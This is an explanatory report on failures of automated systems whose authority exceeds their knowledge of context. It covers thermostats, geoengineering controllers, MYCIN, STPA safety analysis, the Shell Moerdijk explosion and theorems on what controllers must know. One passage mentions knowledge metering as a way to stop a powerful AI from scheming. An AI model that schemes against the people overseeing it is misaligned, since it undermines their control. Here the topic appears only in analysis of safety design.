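# Failures of automated systems that act widely but know little about the world

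## What it means for a system to act widely while knowing little

Automated systems are machines and programs that act without a person approving each step. They trade shares, steer aircraft, balance power grids, choose which posts appear on a phone and delete posts that break a rule. Many have very little information about their surroundings. A program that sells shares may use only the price, the trading volume and the time. A program that ranks posts for billions of people may have thousands of measurements of clicks and viewing time, but no information about whether a story is true or whom it might hurt. Usually this limited information is enough. When it isn't, the damage depends on how much the system can do before somebody stops it. In the 2010 Flash Crash, for example, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes.

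### Terms

*Action authority* is what a system can change without a person's approval. It has four measures. Size is how much one action changes, so an order to sell a billion dollars of shares is larger than an order to sell a hundred dollars' worth. Speed is how much the system can do before a person notices and reacts. A program that sends a thousand orders a second will have finished long before its supervisor has read the first. Reach is how many people or things the actions touch, so a spam filter has less reach in one office than at a national mail provider. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the result, which is possible for a deleted post but not for a crashed aircraft. A system can rank high on one measure and low on another. For example, a social media feed changes very little with each choice of post but reaches a large share of humanity.

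A garden sprinkler with a moisture sensor illustrates the other terms. A system's *world model* is everything it represents about its surroundings: which variables exist, their present values, and how they affect one another. The sprinkler's world model contains the dampness of the soil, the time of day, and a rule that water makes soil damper. Here, saying that a machine "knows" something means only that its world model includes it. *Context* is the set of facts outside a system's inputs that change which action is right, such as the presence of a wedding party on the lawn. *Context ignorance* means that the world model lacks a fact that would have changed which action was right. The sprinkler shows context ignorance when it detects dry soil and sprays the wedding guests, because its world model doesn't include them.

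Two other faults can look much the same from outside. *Misspecification* occurs when a goal, reward or rule differs from what the makers or users want. For example, an owner who wants healthy grass sets the target to "as wet as possible", and the roots rot. A *bug* occurs when the running software departs from its specification. For example, the sprinkler starts at six in the evening instead of six in the morning because a programmer mishandled the clock.

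### Scope of action and scope of knowledge

How much a system can do and how much it represents are separate quantities, and all four combinations exist.

| | Narrow action authority | Wide action authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Little knowledge** | A room thermostat | A feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement |
| **Broad knowledge** | A machine translation service | A language-model agent with administrator rights over a company's servers |

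Whether a system knows little is best judged by comparing what it represents with what its actions affect. A chess program represents only the board, but it is not ignorant in any way that matters, because nothing else bears on which move is best.

An AI system can have broad knowledge of the world and still act within narrow limits, as the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). His main example is translation. To translate any text as well as a person does, a system would need to draw on knowledge of human motives, sport, cultural references and technical subjects, and developers have good reason to keep adding more. However much it knows, the system still only takes in text and produces text, because it is trained for that task and its interface permits nothing else. Developers don't need to define translation formally, because the training data and the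 measures of success define the task implicitly.

Drexler did not claim that this holds for every task, and left open how many tasks resemble translation. Ordinary engineering objectives limit a system's purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. Self-driving software, for example, drives particular cars, usually on particular streets. Without such limits, the reassurance no longer holds. Drexler warned that similar understanding in the service of unconstrained profit maximization by autonomous corporations could bring enormous risks.

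In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) suggested making powerful learning systems safer through "knowledge metering", which means controlling what information they receive. A specialist in aircraft design, for example, would never acquire the knowledge of language or politics that a dangerous plan would require. Such specialists also act narrowly, because they only deliver answers to the problems that people assign them. The systems discussed in the rest of this report know little but act widely, the opposite of machine translation, which combines broad knowledge with narrow action. Their lack of knowledge may still prevent scheming, but it does nothing to prevent accidents.

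### A thermostat with more and more to control

The thermostat is a good test case because its knowledge is easy to list. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, used it to ask when it makes sense to speak of machines as having beliefs. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy, 1983) proposed that a thermostat has three possible beliefs, that the room is too hot, too cold, or all right. It does not believe that it is a thermostat. McCarthy also quoted the instructions for an electric blanket, which tell the owner not to leave the control on a radiator. There it would register a hot room and turn the blanket down, leaving the bed too cold. On a draughty window sill, it would register a cold room and make the bed too hot.

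The electric blanket control on the radiator has no bug, and its goal is the one the sleeper wants, but it has no information about where it is. This is a pure form of context ignorance. The result is a bad night for the sleeper, who can fix the problem by moving the control to a table.

A smart thermostat adds a clock and a schedule to its temperature reading, but it still has no information about the neighbours or the power grid. Many turn the heating down at night and, by default, turn it up again before dawn. Nanowerk's *Smart thermostats inadvertently strain electric power grids* (2022) described research at Cornell University which found that the devices do this at the same time, without anyone having intended it, and cause demand to spike. Utility Dive, covering the same research, reported that the average morning peak in heating demand in the smart-thermostat data was 40% higher than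 in earlier estimates, which had not allowed for homes warming up again after an automatic night-time reduction. Each thermostat does the right thing for its own house, but together they affect the grid because so many share the same default.

So far, this problem is mostly a prediction. Max Zhang, a co-author, said that electric heat pumps were still too rare to strain the grid, but that the problem would grow as the north-eastern United States electrified its heating. One part of it is easy to fix. At Cornell's graduate housing, the heat pumps start after a randomized delay, which breaks up the surge even though they have no information about one another. The broader morning peak, which comes when solar panels produce little, is harder to address, and Zhang proposed better insulation.

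The last example is a system that works like a thermostat but acts on the whole planet. Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the Earth by putting sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere, where it would form particles that reflect sunlight. Researchers study it in climate models, and some of their simulated controllers work much like thermostats. *Exploring divergent long-term stratospheric aerosol injection scenarios* (Lee, Tilmes and Bednarz, 2026) describes one that ran for 150 simulated years. It adjusted the yearly injection to hold a single number, the global mean temperature, at its target.

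The global mean temperature can be on target when almost nowhere is at the right temperature. Injection near the equator, a common choice in early experiments, tends to overcool the tropics and undercool the poles. Later experiments split the injection equally between 30° north and 30° south, and Lee and colleagues describe the results in four climate models under the same rule, which used only the global mean. One model overcooled the northern hemisphere, another cooled both hemispheres fairly evenly, and two still had significant warming in the Arctic. A controller following that rule cannot detect these differences.

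*Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes a simulated world with oceans 4 °C warmer, in which an optimization program chose how strongly to cool each of five bands of sea. When the program's score depended only on the average temperature over land, it removed most of the warming by concentrating its cooling on the equator. The equatorial band lies under the belt of rising air that produces tropical rain, so the cooling replaced an excess of rain there with a deficit of about the same size. When the score depended on the whole map of land temperatures, the program removed a comparable share of the warming with about 10% more cooling effort, and its error in equatorial rainfall was almost ten times smaller, even though the score did not include rainfall.

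More numbers do not always help, however; the added variables must bear on the harm in question. Lee and colleagues also ran two controllers that managed three temperature measures each: the global mean, the difference between the hemispheres and the difference between equator and poles. Both met the same targets. In one run the Atlantic's overturning current kept weakening, but more slowly. In the other the weakening stopped, as it also did under the one-number controller.

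As the thermostat's authority widened, the facts relevant to the right action expanded from the temperature of a room to the load on a grid to the rain over the tropics, but its world model stayed the same. Gaps in its knowledge that had been harmless now affected whether it acted correctly. The danger here comes from combining ignorance with authority, since neither is dangerous by itself.

### Two early warnings

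Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described half of this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). People can in theory criticize and correct what a machine does, but a machine that works much faster than they do may finish before they understand what it is doing, and then their criticism comes too late to matter. An off switch is not much use if the operator doesn't know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because they cannot feel where their limbs are.

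Wiener also warned that machines can carry out instructions too literally. He retold the stories of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until the boy nearly drowns, and the monkey's paw, which grants a wish for £200 through compensation for a son's death. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that when an action is too fast and irrevocable for anyone to intervene, people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

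Wiener's diagnosis was a wrong purpose, or misspecification, which does not quite fit the bottle factory. The factory will overproduce if its goal is maximum output, even when it has sales data, and it will still overproduce if the goal is changed to profit but it has no sales data. The owner needs to fix both the goal and the data, or cap the stock of bottles, which requires neither fix.

Expert systems, programs that embody a specialist's knowledge of one field, were the most successful products of AI research when McCarthy (1984) wrote about them. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* called them "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognize their own limitations. Its example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. MYCIN asked for the patient's symptoms and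 laboratory results and recommended antibiotics. When used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists.

MYCIN's world model contained bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. If a user told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely be dead long before the course ended. McCarthy's section *Common Sense Knowledge* explains that the damaged intestines lose fluid while the antibiotic works, and that this fluid loss is what kills. MYCIN did not predict the effects of its treatments, so it could not represent two processes running at once, one faster than the other.

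No patient died from MYCIN's lack of knowledge, since it never went into regular use and could only advise. McCarthy's section *Common Sense Reasoning* records an audience member's argument that a patient's safety requires at least two of the program, the physician and the patient to have common sense. McCarthy replied that the physician was supposed to supply it, and that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed any of its own. Many useful programs, including chess programs, had none. But if a hospital had connected MYCIN to the drug supply with no physician involved, the unchanged program would have let cholera patients die of dehydration.

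McCarthy's draft *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983) describes common-sense thinking as a combination of general and situational knowledge. *General knowledge* is knowledge of what is true of the world at large, such as that cholera drains the body of fluid. *Situational knowledge* is knowledge of what is true here and now, such as that this blanket control is lying on a radiator. MYCIN lacked general knowledge and the blanket control lacked situational knowledge, and fixing one kind of gap does not necessarily fix the other.

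### The question

A sceptic could deny that MYCIN and the blanket control failed, or would have failed, because of what they did not know. On this view, "ignorance of context" is a euphemism for a badly chosen goal or, occasionally, faulty code, and engineers already have methods for handling both. MYCIN's rule for cholera was a bad rule because it aimed to kill the bacteria, when everybody wanted the patient to survive. The cooling program that dried the equator is stronger evidence for this view. Its calculations ran through a complete climate model, including rainfall, and its two versions differed only in how Dubey and colleagues scored them.

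However, rewording the goal would not have given the blanket control any information about where it was. If cases like this account for much of the harm, better goals and cleaner code will not prevent that harm, and the remedy has to be more knowledge or less authority. What needs fixing therefore depends on whether ignorance of context is a source of failure in its own right.

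## How a controller causes harm when its model of the world is wrong

Safety engineering has a theory of accidents that fits the blanket control on the radiator better than a wrong goal or faulty code does. It starts from cases in which every part works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes one in which the car ferries of coastal Washington state came to a standstill one day because rental cars would not drive off the boats. A rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, as every parked car does on a moving ferry. No component of the car had failed. The device detected motion and the state of the engine, but it had no information about whether the car was on a boat.

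Older methods of safety analysis struggle with such cases because they treat an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and at a certain pressure the tank bursts. Engineers break the chain with stronger parts, barriers or spares. This works for parts that wear out, such as pumps and valves, but software doesn't wear out. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Nancy Leveson (2026) attributes most software-related losses to errors in the requirements.

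### The control loop

Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Its basic unit is a feedback loop. A *controller*, which may be a person or a program, must keep some process within safe limits, such as the pressure in a reactor below a given value. It has a *process model*, the part of its world model that describes the present state of the thing it controls. This may be a handful of variables in a program, and engineers usually call it a mental model when the controller is a person. Based on this model, the controller issues a *control action*, such as opening a valve. Sensors then return *feedback* on the state of the process, which updates the model for the next action.

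A control loop can cause harm because a valve jams or a sensor breaks, as in the older theories, or because the controller's rule for choosing actions is wrong. It can also cause harm when the rule is right but the process model is wrong. The controller then takes an action that would be safe in the state it models but is dangerous in the actual state. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* gives the example of a controller whose model includes catalyst in a reactor when nobody has added any. The model may be wrong from the start, because of poor training or a software flaw, or it may become wrong later because feedback is incorrect, missing or late.

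Managers and regulators count as controllers too. A regulator acts on a model of a company built from inspections, and that model can be wrong, just as a sensor reading can.

Leveson's accident model, STAMP, attributes all accidents to one root cause, a control structure that was inadequate to prevent them. No accident could contradict a claim this broad, so STAMP alone cannot prove that a controller's ignorance causes harm. It is useful because it requires an investigator to examine the controller's information separately from the rule the controller follows.

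### Four kinds of unsafe action

Leveson and Thomas also use STAMP to look for hazards in advance, with a procedure called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, and draw the control loops. For each control action, they then work out when it would be unsafe and how the controller could come to take it. An action can be unsafe in four ways, which Leveson and Thomas illustrate with an aircraft's automatic brake.

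| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The brake does not engage after landing, although the crew have armed it |
| Given when harmful | The brake engages during a normal takeoff |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The brake engages too many seconds after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The brake releases before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

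STPA is a worst-case analysis, so an unsafe action goes on the list even if the pilots would probably catch it or the aircraft has a second braking system.

Braking is dangerous on takeoff and necessary on landing, so an aircraft's brake controller needs some way to tell the two apart. In STPA, analysts work out from each of a controller's tasks what its process model must contain, and from that what feedback it must receive. A controller that brakes automatically on landing needs a variable for whether the aircraft has landed, and a source for that variable, such as a switch that detects weight on the wheels.

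### Five deficiencies of a model

Leveson classifies bad process models by where the information went wrong. Classifying the gap between the model and the world also helps when comparing accidents. The five deficiencies listed below are this reference's own classification, which builds on hers.

A controller's model may lack a relevant variable. The anti-theft device had no variable for whether it was on a ferry, and a better motion sensor would not have added one.

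A controller's model may include a variable but give it the wrong value. The Mars Polar Lander used engines to slow its descent, and its software had to shut them off at touchdown. Sensitive sensors on the legs detected touchdown, and they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the software engineers had started the program early to even out the load on the processor. The program registered a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up.

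A value in the controller's model may be stale, meaning that it was right when the controller last received it but is now wrong. A garden sprinkler that reads its moisture sensor only once each morning can water the lawn an hour after an afternoon storm.

A controller may misjudge what an action will do because its model contains a wrong causal relation. During a planned test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired what should have been a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

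The model may also leave out the controller's own effects. The smart thermostats that turn up the heating before dawn have no variable for the combined load they put on the grid.

Strictly, "process model" means the description of the present state, which can lack a variable or contain a wrong or stale value. Wrong causal relations and omitted effects are faults in other parts of the world model and need different repairs. A better or faster sensor can correct a wrong or stale value, but it cannot correct a wrong assumption about what a command does or measure a quantity that nobody thought to measure.

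### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

Several of these deficiencies occurred together on 3 June 2014, when a reactor exploded during a restart at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Debris landed up to 800 metres away, and two workers suffered bruises and second-degree burns. The Dutch Safety Board (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid) reconstructed the evening almost minute by minute in *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015).

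The unit had two reactors packed with pellets of catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction. Workers had just replaced the pellets, and before production could resume, the operators had to warm the unit by circulating ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid, over the new pellets. Shell treated this step as harmless. In a 1977 laboratory test, ethylbenzene had not reacted when heated to 130 °C with the catalyst then in use. Shell later adopted another catalyst, and in 2011 the manufacturer changed how it made that one, which raised the content of chromium(VI) compounds from at most 0.2% to as much as 5%. The catalyst's safety data sheet showed the change, but Shell did not notice it and did not repeat the test.

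Heating began at 20:56. A spray of ethylbenzene and nitrogen was supposed to keep every catalyst pellet wet so that the liquid would carry off any heat. The nitrogen flow was about 240 kilograms an hour. The designers had calculated that the unit needed 475, and Shell calculated after the accident that it needed about 1,700. Some pellets therefore stayed dry. At about 90 °C the ethylbenzene began to react with the catalyst, and in the dry zones there was no liquid to carry the heat away. The reactors had too few temperature sensors to detect these hot spots. Meanwhile, the panel operator saw that the unit was warming too slowly and added heat.

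At 22:16 the liquid rose too high in a vessel that separated gas from liquid after the second reactor. As designed, an automatic protection system shut the outlet to the flare, the burner that disposes of waste gas, to keep flammable liquid out. But gas left the unit through the same outlet, so shutting it also trapped the rising pressure. The system's rule was based on the liquid level and took no account of the effect on the gas. The level soon fell back, but the outlet stayed shut. By 22:45 the pressure had slowly risen to 7.8 bar. The first high-pressure alarm came at 22:48:03, and the second reactor burst 23 seconds later.

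Leveson concludes that none of the physical controls failed until the vessels themselves gave way. That is true of the controls that closed the outlet, but it is less certain for the failure to reopen it. In the Safety Board's main account, the operator had to open the outlet by hand, as earlier that evening, and did not. Leveson also quotes the Board as unable to explain why a reset followed the first high-level alarm but not the second, and she wants the software examined closely. If the software should have reopened the outlet, a bug was one of the causes.

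The outlet stayed shut for 32 minutes, long enough for someone to act. Like Wiener's patient, the operators had the means to act but lacked information. They could have opened the outlet or stopped the heating, and they had been trained to stabilize, slow or stop a process that exceeded its limits. But the levels had also fluctuated during earlier restarts, so alarms seemed normal. Neither the panel operator nor the team leader had ever restarted this unit after a catalyst change. The control system gave them little help because Shell had set it up for normal production and had not automated the warming phase.

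The mistaken belief that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst did the most to shape these conditions, because designers, managers and operators all shared it. They therefore saw no need to look for hot spots during warming or to specify a minimum flow of nitrogen in the instructions. The designers also ruled out a fast build-up of pressure, so the relief valves could not cope with one.

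An earlier incident in China shows how hard it is to identify one missing fact as decisive. At Shell's plant in Nanhai in 2010, a runaway reaction during warming raised temperatures above 685 °C, but nothing exploded. The gas outlet had been reopened in time, which probably helped. But the central pump had also stopped, cutting off the supply of ethylbenzene, and the crew had circulated the liquid for six hours before heating it. Nanhai therefore does not establish that an open outlet would have saved the reactor at Moerdijk. Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak and did not pursue the operators' suspicion that ethylbenzene was responsible, so the false belief about ethylbenzene persisted for another four years.

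People in an organization have trouble noticing a belief they all share. One lesson Shell's safety engineer Marion den Hollander drew was that development and design teams must let outsiders help review their experiments, according to *Boom what happened*, an article from the Dutch engineers' institute KIVI. A company can also be responsible for an accident in which no part broke. A Dutch court fined Shell €2.5 million for failing to prevent the explosion and for a separate breach of emissions limits (Meijer, 2019, *Dutch Court Orders Shell to Pay $2.8 mln Fine*).

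### Finding the gap beforehand

Shell had skipped the warming phase in its safety studies because it seemed harmless. Nobody can say whether STPA would have caught the problem, but Leveson reports one direct test of STPA against HAZOP, the hazard and operability study common in the process industry. A HAZOP team asks what would happen if conditions in a plant deviated from their intended values, for example if a pipe had no flow. Jamal and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods on a system that removes carbon dioxide at a fertilizer plant and has both automatic and human controls.

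An experienced HAZOP team had analysed the system before it started up, and independent reviewers had checked the results for omissions. The analysis produced 436 actions, many of them about interlocks, alarms and procedures. But the team missed that a valve supplying seal gas had to close whenever a unit called the methanator shut down. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire once the plant was running.

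An STPA team then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information available before start-up. It was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, spent less than half the time and knew the plant less well, though it could ask questions that arose from the analysis. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves, but only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrections made after it.

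HAZOP also inadequately covered missing logic in controllers, missing feedback, conflicting commands from two controllers, and automatic shutdowns that work in every case but one. These faults are largely in the information a controller gets or how it uses that information. A search for deviations can miss them because a controller may lack crucial information while every flow and pressure is still at its intended value.

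The result is encouraging for STPA, but a single comparison is limited evidence. It covered one system, with one team for each method, so differences between the teams may explain part of the result. HAZOP had also already missed the fire, so it could not have done better than STPA on that point. A fairer test would include hazards that HAZOP had caught. Leveson doesn't say how many recommendations STPA produced, so readers can't tell how many were needless. She is also STPA's leading advocate, and Thomas, her co-author on the handbook, appears to have helped write the comparison.

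Leveson's claims have become more cautious. The 2018 handbook stated that in all of the many evaluations to date, STPA had found everything the older methods found, and more. In 2026 she wrote that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist, and that the published ones often used expert HAZOP teams but beginners in STPA.

### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any method could find all such flaws. He developed this view after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarizes and criticizes it. Perrow was concerned with systems that combine two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot immediately understand. *Tight coupling* means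 that a change in one part rapidly changes others, with little slack to absorb a mistake. Perrow argued that accidents are "normal" in a system with both properties, meaning that some will happen that nobody could have foreseen or prevented.

On this view, extra safety devices make things worse because they add complexity and encourage people to take risks. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems where an accident would be extremely serious.

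Dulac and colleagues accept the two properties and find the argument about redundancy compelling, but they object that Perrow considered no other way of making a system safer. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material, remove unnecessary complexity or loosen the coupling. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened the coupling, dividing the airspace into sectors with carefully limited handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Engineers can also limit harm without predicting every cause, as they do by putting lifeboats on a ship. But loosening the coupling often makes a system less capable or less efficient, and engineers cannot decide by themselves how much risk is worth accepting.

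Moerdijk gives some support to each side. The protection system that trapped the gas was the kind of safety device that worried Perrow. The unit was also tightly coupled, since one central pump served both reactors and one flow could disturb another through the connected pipes. However, the accident was foreseeable. The Safety Board found that a basic test would have revealed the reaction. The catalyst's manufacturer had also recommended gas as the general method for preparing the pellets, though it did not rule out others, and Shell used liquid ethylbenzene instead.

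Removing one hazard can introduce another. Shell's first plant of this type at Moerdijk kept the pellets submerged, so none could stay dry. The company later switched to spraying them, partly because the reactors could then run at much lower pressure and temperature, which was in itself safer.

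## What theory says a controller needs to know

In STPA, analysts work out separately for each controller which variables its process model must contain. Researchers in cybernetics, physics and AI have looked for general answers by trying to prove that any controller that does its job well enough must have a certain amount of information about what it controls. Some of their theorems have become slogans that overstate what was proved, so each theorem's conditions matter.

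### Enough responses for every disturbance

W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, treated control as a game in which a disturbance occurs, the controller responds, and the two together determine the outcome. Ashby's *law of requisite variety* applies when, for any fixed response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome. In that case, if there are D possible disturbances and R possible responses, the controller cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below D divided by R.

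Suppose a helmsman can set the rudder in only three positions and may face nine different winds. With the rudder fixed, each wind would push the boat to a different place. The helmsman can reduce these nine places to three at best by choosing the right setting for each wind. Reaching the same harbour in every wind would take at least nine settings.

The law of requisite variety specifies how many responses a controller needs, but those responses are useless without information about which disturbance it faces. A helmsman with nine rudder settings who cannot tell the winds apart does no better than one with a fixed rudder. The online article *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that a controller that reacts the same way to two different disturbances will get two different outcomes, so its control is imperfect.

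The same article contains an objection to Ashby's slogan that "only variety can destroy variety". A bacterium has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment. Passive buffers can also absorb disturbances, as a heavy keel steadies a boat, and the more they absorb, the fewer responses the controller needs. The law alone therefore doesn't set a minimum for how much a controller must know.

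### Whether a good regulator must be a model

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove that good control requires building a model. They measured success by the *entropy* of the outcomes, a measure of their unpredictability. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and one bit if it is as uncertain as a fair coin toss. Their theorem concerns the regulators, or controllers, that make this entropy as low as possible. The simplest of these always take the same action when the system is in the same state.

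To prove this, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Outcomes would be more predictable if it more often took the action whose outcome is more common overall, so the regulator was not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can always take just one of them without making outcomes less predictable.

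The good regulator theorem proves much less than its paper's title promises, because it treats any rule that assigns an action to each state as a "model". A doorstop counts as a model of the wind because it does the same thing in every wind and the door stays put. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. He also noted that the proof gives the regulator perfect information about the system's state, so it doesn't address regulators that lack this information. The theorem's standard of success, low entropy, is also odd, since a heater jammed at full power would score perfectly if it kept a bedroom at exactly 40 °C.

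In Wentworth's repair, the regulator has to store information before it is clear what the information will be used for. For example, a nurse going off duty writes a note for the night nurse, who will have only the note and whatever call comes in. The note can be a single number if the only possible call is about one patient's temperature, but if any call might come, it must contain everything the day's observations revealed about the patients.

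Wentworth proved that under four conditions the stored information must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities that the observations support, so that it deserves the name of a model:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- Its information arrives in at least two stages.
- It stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The later information can pose many different problems, enough that any difference in the probabilities would change the best action in at least one of them.

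A thermostat doesn't meet the last condition because it faces only one problem. So neither version of the theorem shows that a controller with a single fixed job needs a model in any interesting sense.

### What one bit of information can buy

A result from physics puts a number on the value of observation. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared a controller that acts blindly with one that observes the system first. They proved that

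ΔH(with observation) ≤ ΔH(blind) + I

where ΔH is the reduction in the system's entropy and I is the number of bits of information that the controller gets about the system's state. Each bit observed buys at most one extra bit of reduction in disorder.

Their simplest example amounts to a switch that is equally likely to be up or down, and a controller that can either flip it or leave it alone. A controller that can't see the switch can't change those odds. A controller that observes the position, which is one bit of information, can ensure the switch always ends up down. But if the controller could also push the switch down from either position, it would need no information. How much a controller needs to know therefore depends on what actions it can take.

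In a chaotic system, small differences grow quickly, so a controller may have to gather information at a steady rate just to stop its uncertainty from growing. If the uncertainty doubles at each step, the controller needs at least one bit per step. Physicists are still refining such limits, for example in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026).

The theorem sets a maximum, and a controller can easily fail to use what it observes. Touchette and Lloyd also note that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy, as the overheated bedroom shows. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves controllers that use memory, learning and adaptation to future work.

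### Agents that face new environments and new goals

More recent theorems cover AI agents that must perform well across many situations, a much stronger requirement than doing one job. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) asks whether an agent whose environment changes needs a *causal model*, which represents how variables influence one another and can therefore predict the effects of interfering with them. The paper measures the agent's failure by *regret*, the difference between its average payoff and the best achievable one.

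One theorem covers almost all decision problems of a certain type. If an agent chooses optimally under every change in a large set, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its payoff. The set includes changes to each variable in the environment and random mixtures of those changes. If the agent's payoff falls slightly short of the best possible, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small shortfalls the possible error grows in proportion. It has also been proved that a good enough causal model is sufficient for finding good decisions under such changes.

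An agent's choices can reveal the probabilities it acts on. Suppose an agent gains 1 by carrying an umbrella in the rain, loses 1 by carrying it on a dry day, and gets 0 if it leaves the umbrella at home. It should carry the umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not. An experimenter tells the agent that a machine will force rain on randomly chosen days, and gradually raises the fraction of days chosen. If the agent starts carrying the umbrella when the fraction passes 37.5%, it must be acting as if the natural chance of rain is 20%, because the total chance of rain is then 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. The general proof uses switching points like this one to recover the whole causal model.

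Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on the patients, so, to judge their risks well from the first day, he needs to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI would need similar knowledge to do the same.

The theorem also implies that if an agent's choices do not encode even an approximate causal model, its regret must exceed the permitted level under at least one change in the set, however its makers built or trained it. The theorem doesn't identify that change or show how likely it is. For example, an electric blanket control that cannot represent its own location may work for years on a bedside table, then fail when somebody leaves it on a radiator.

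It is unclear how far this applies to real controllers. Very few systems are expected to cope with changes to every variable in their environment, and an agent that copes with fewer changes may need only part of the causal model. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. This assumption suits a program that sorts patients by risk but not one that heats a house or trades shares, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. They consider only changes to existing variables, not the addition of new ones.

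Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents whose actions do affect the environment and that must achieve many different goals in it. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. On every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, so δ measures how far it falls short. Now take any action in any state, and let P be the true probability that it leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

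√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a flawless agent (δ = 0) with goals of up to 51 sub-goals, the estimated probability of an event whose true probability is one half is off by at most 0.1. With up to 5,001 sub-goals, the maximum error falls to 0.01. In experiments in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the estimates became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

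The theorem guarantees little about an agent's knowledge of rare events. For an event with a probability of 1%, the same flawless agent with 51 sub-goals has a maximum error of about two percentage points. That is larger than the probability itself, so the theorem does not rule out that the agent treats the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that agents with limited goals or some failures need not learn every rare transition.

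They also proved that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action needs no such world model. Its choices can be optimal by that standard without containing any usable information about the probabilities. Coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An agent that knows two variables change together can plan well in a familiar environment, but if somebody interferes with one of them, it also needs to know which causes which.

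The 2025 proof assumes the agent can observe the complete state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of it, as is usual outside a laboratory. None of these results requires the agent to have a complete model of the world. A model only has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

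### Cases that look identical

The theorems on agents show that an agent's ignorance must worsen its performance under some change, but not by how much. The loss is easy to calculate when the ignorance comes from *indistinguishable cases*, which are situations that look identical to a system but call for different actions. A program chooses its action from its inputs, including whatever it has stored from earlier inputs, so it must treat two cases the same way if their inputs are the same. Choosing at random does not help, because the expected result is only an average of the results of the fixed choices.

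A program that cannot tell certain cases apart does best by taking the action with the highest average payoff across them. The gap between that payoff and the average it could get by distinguishing the cases is its minimum error. Better code or more careful tuning can reduce the error to this minimum, but not below it unless the program's inputs, available actions or payoffs change.

Suppose an action gains 1 in 99% of cases and loses 200 in the other 1%, and doing nothing earns 0. A system that always acts earns 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01 per case on average. A system that can tell the cases apart acts only in the harmless ones and averages 0.99. The table also gives results for a loss of 50 and totals for a million cases.

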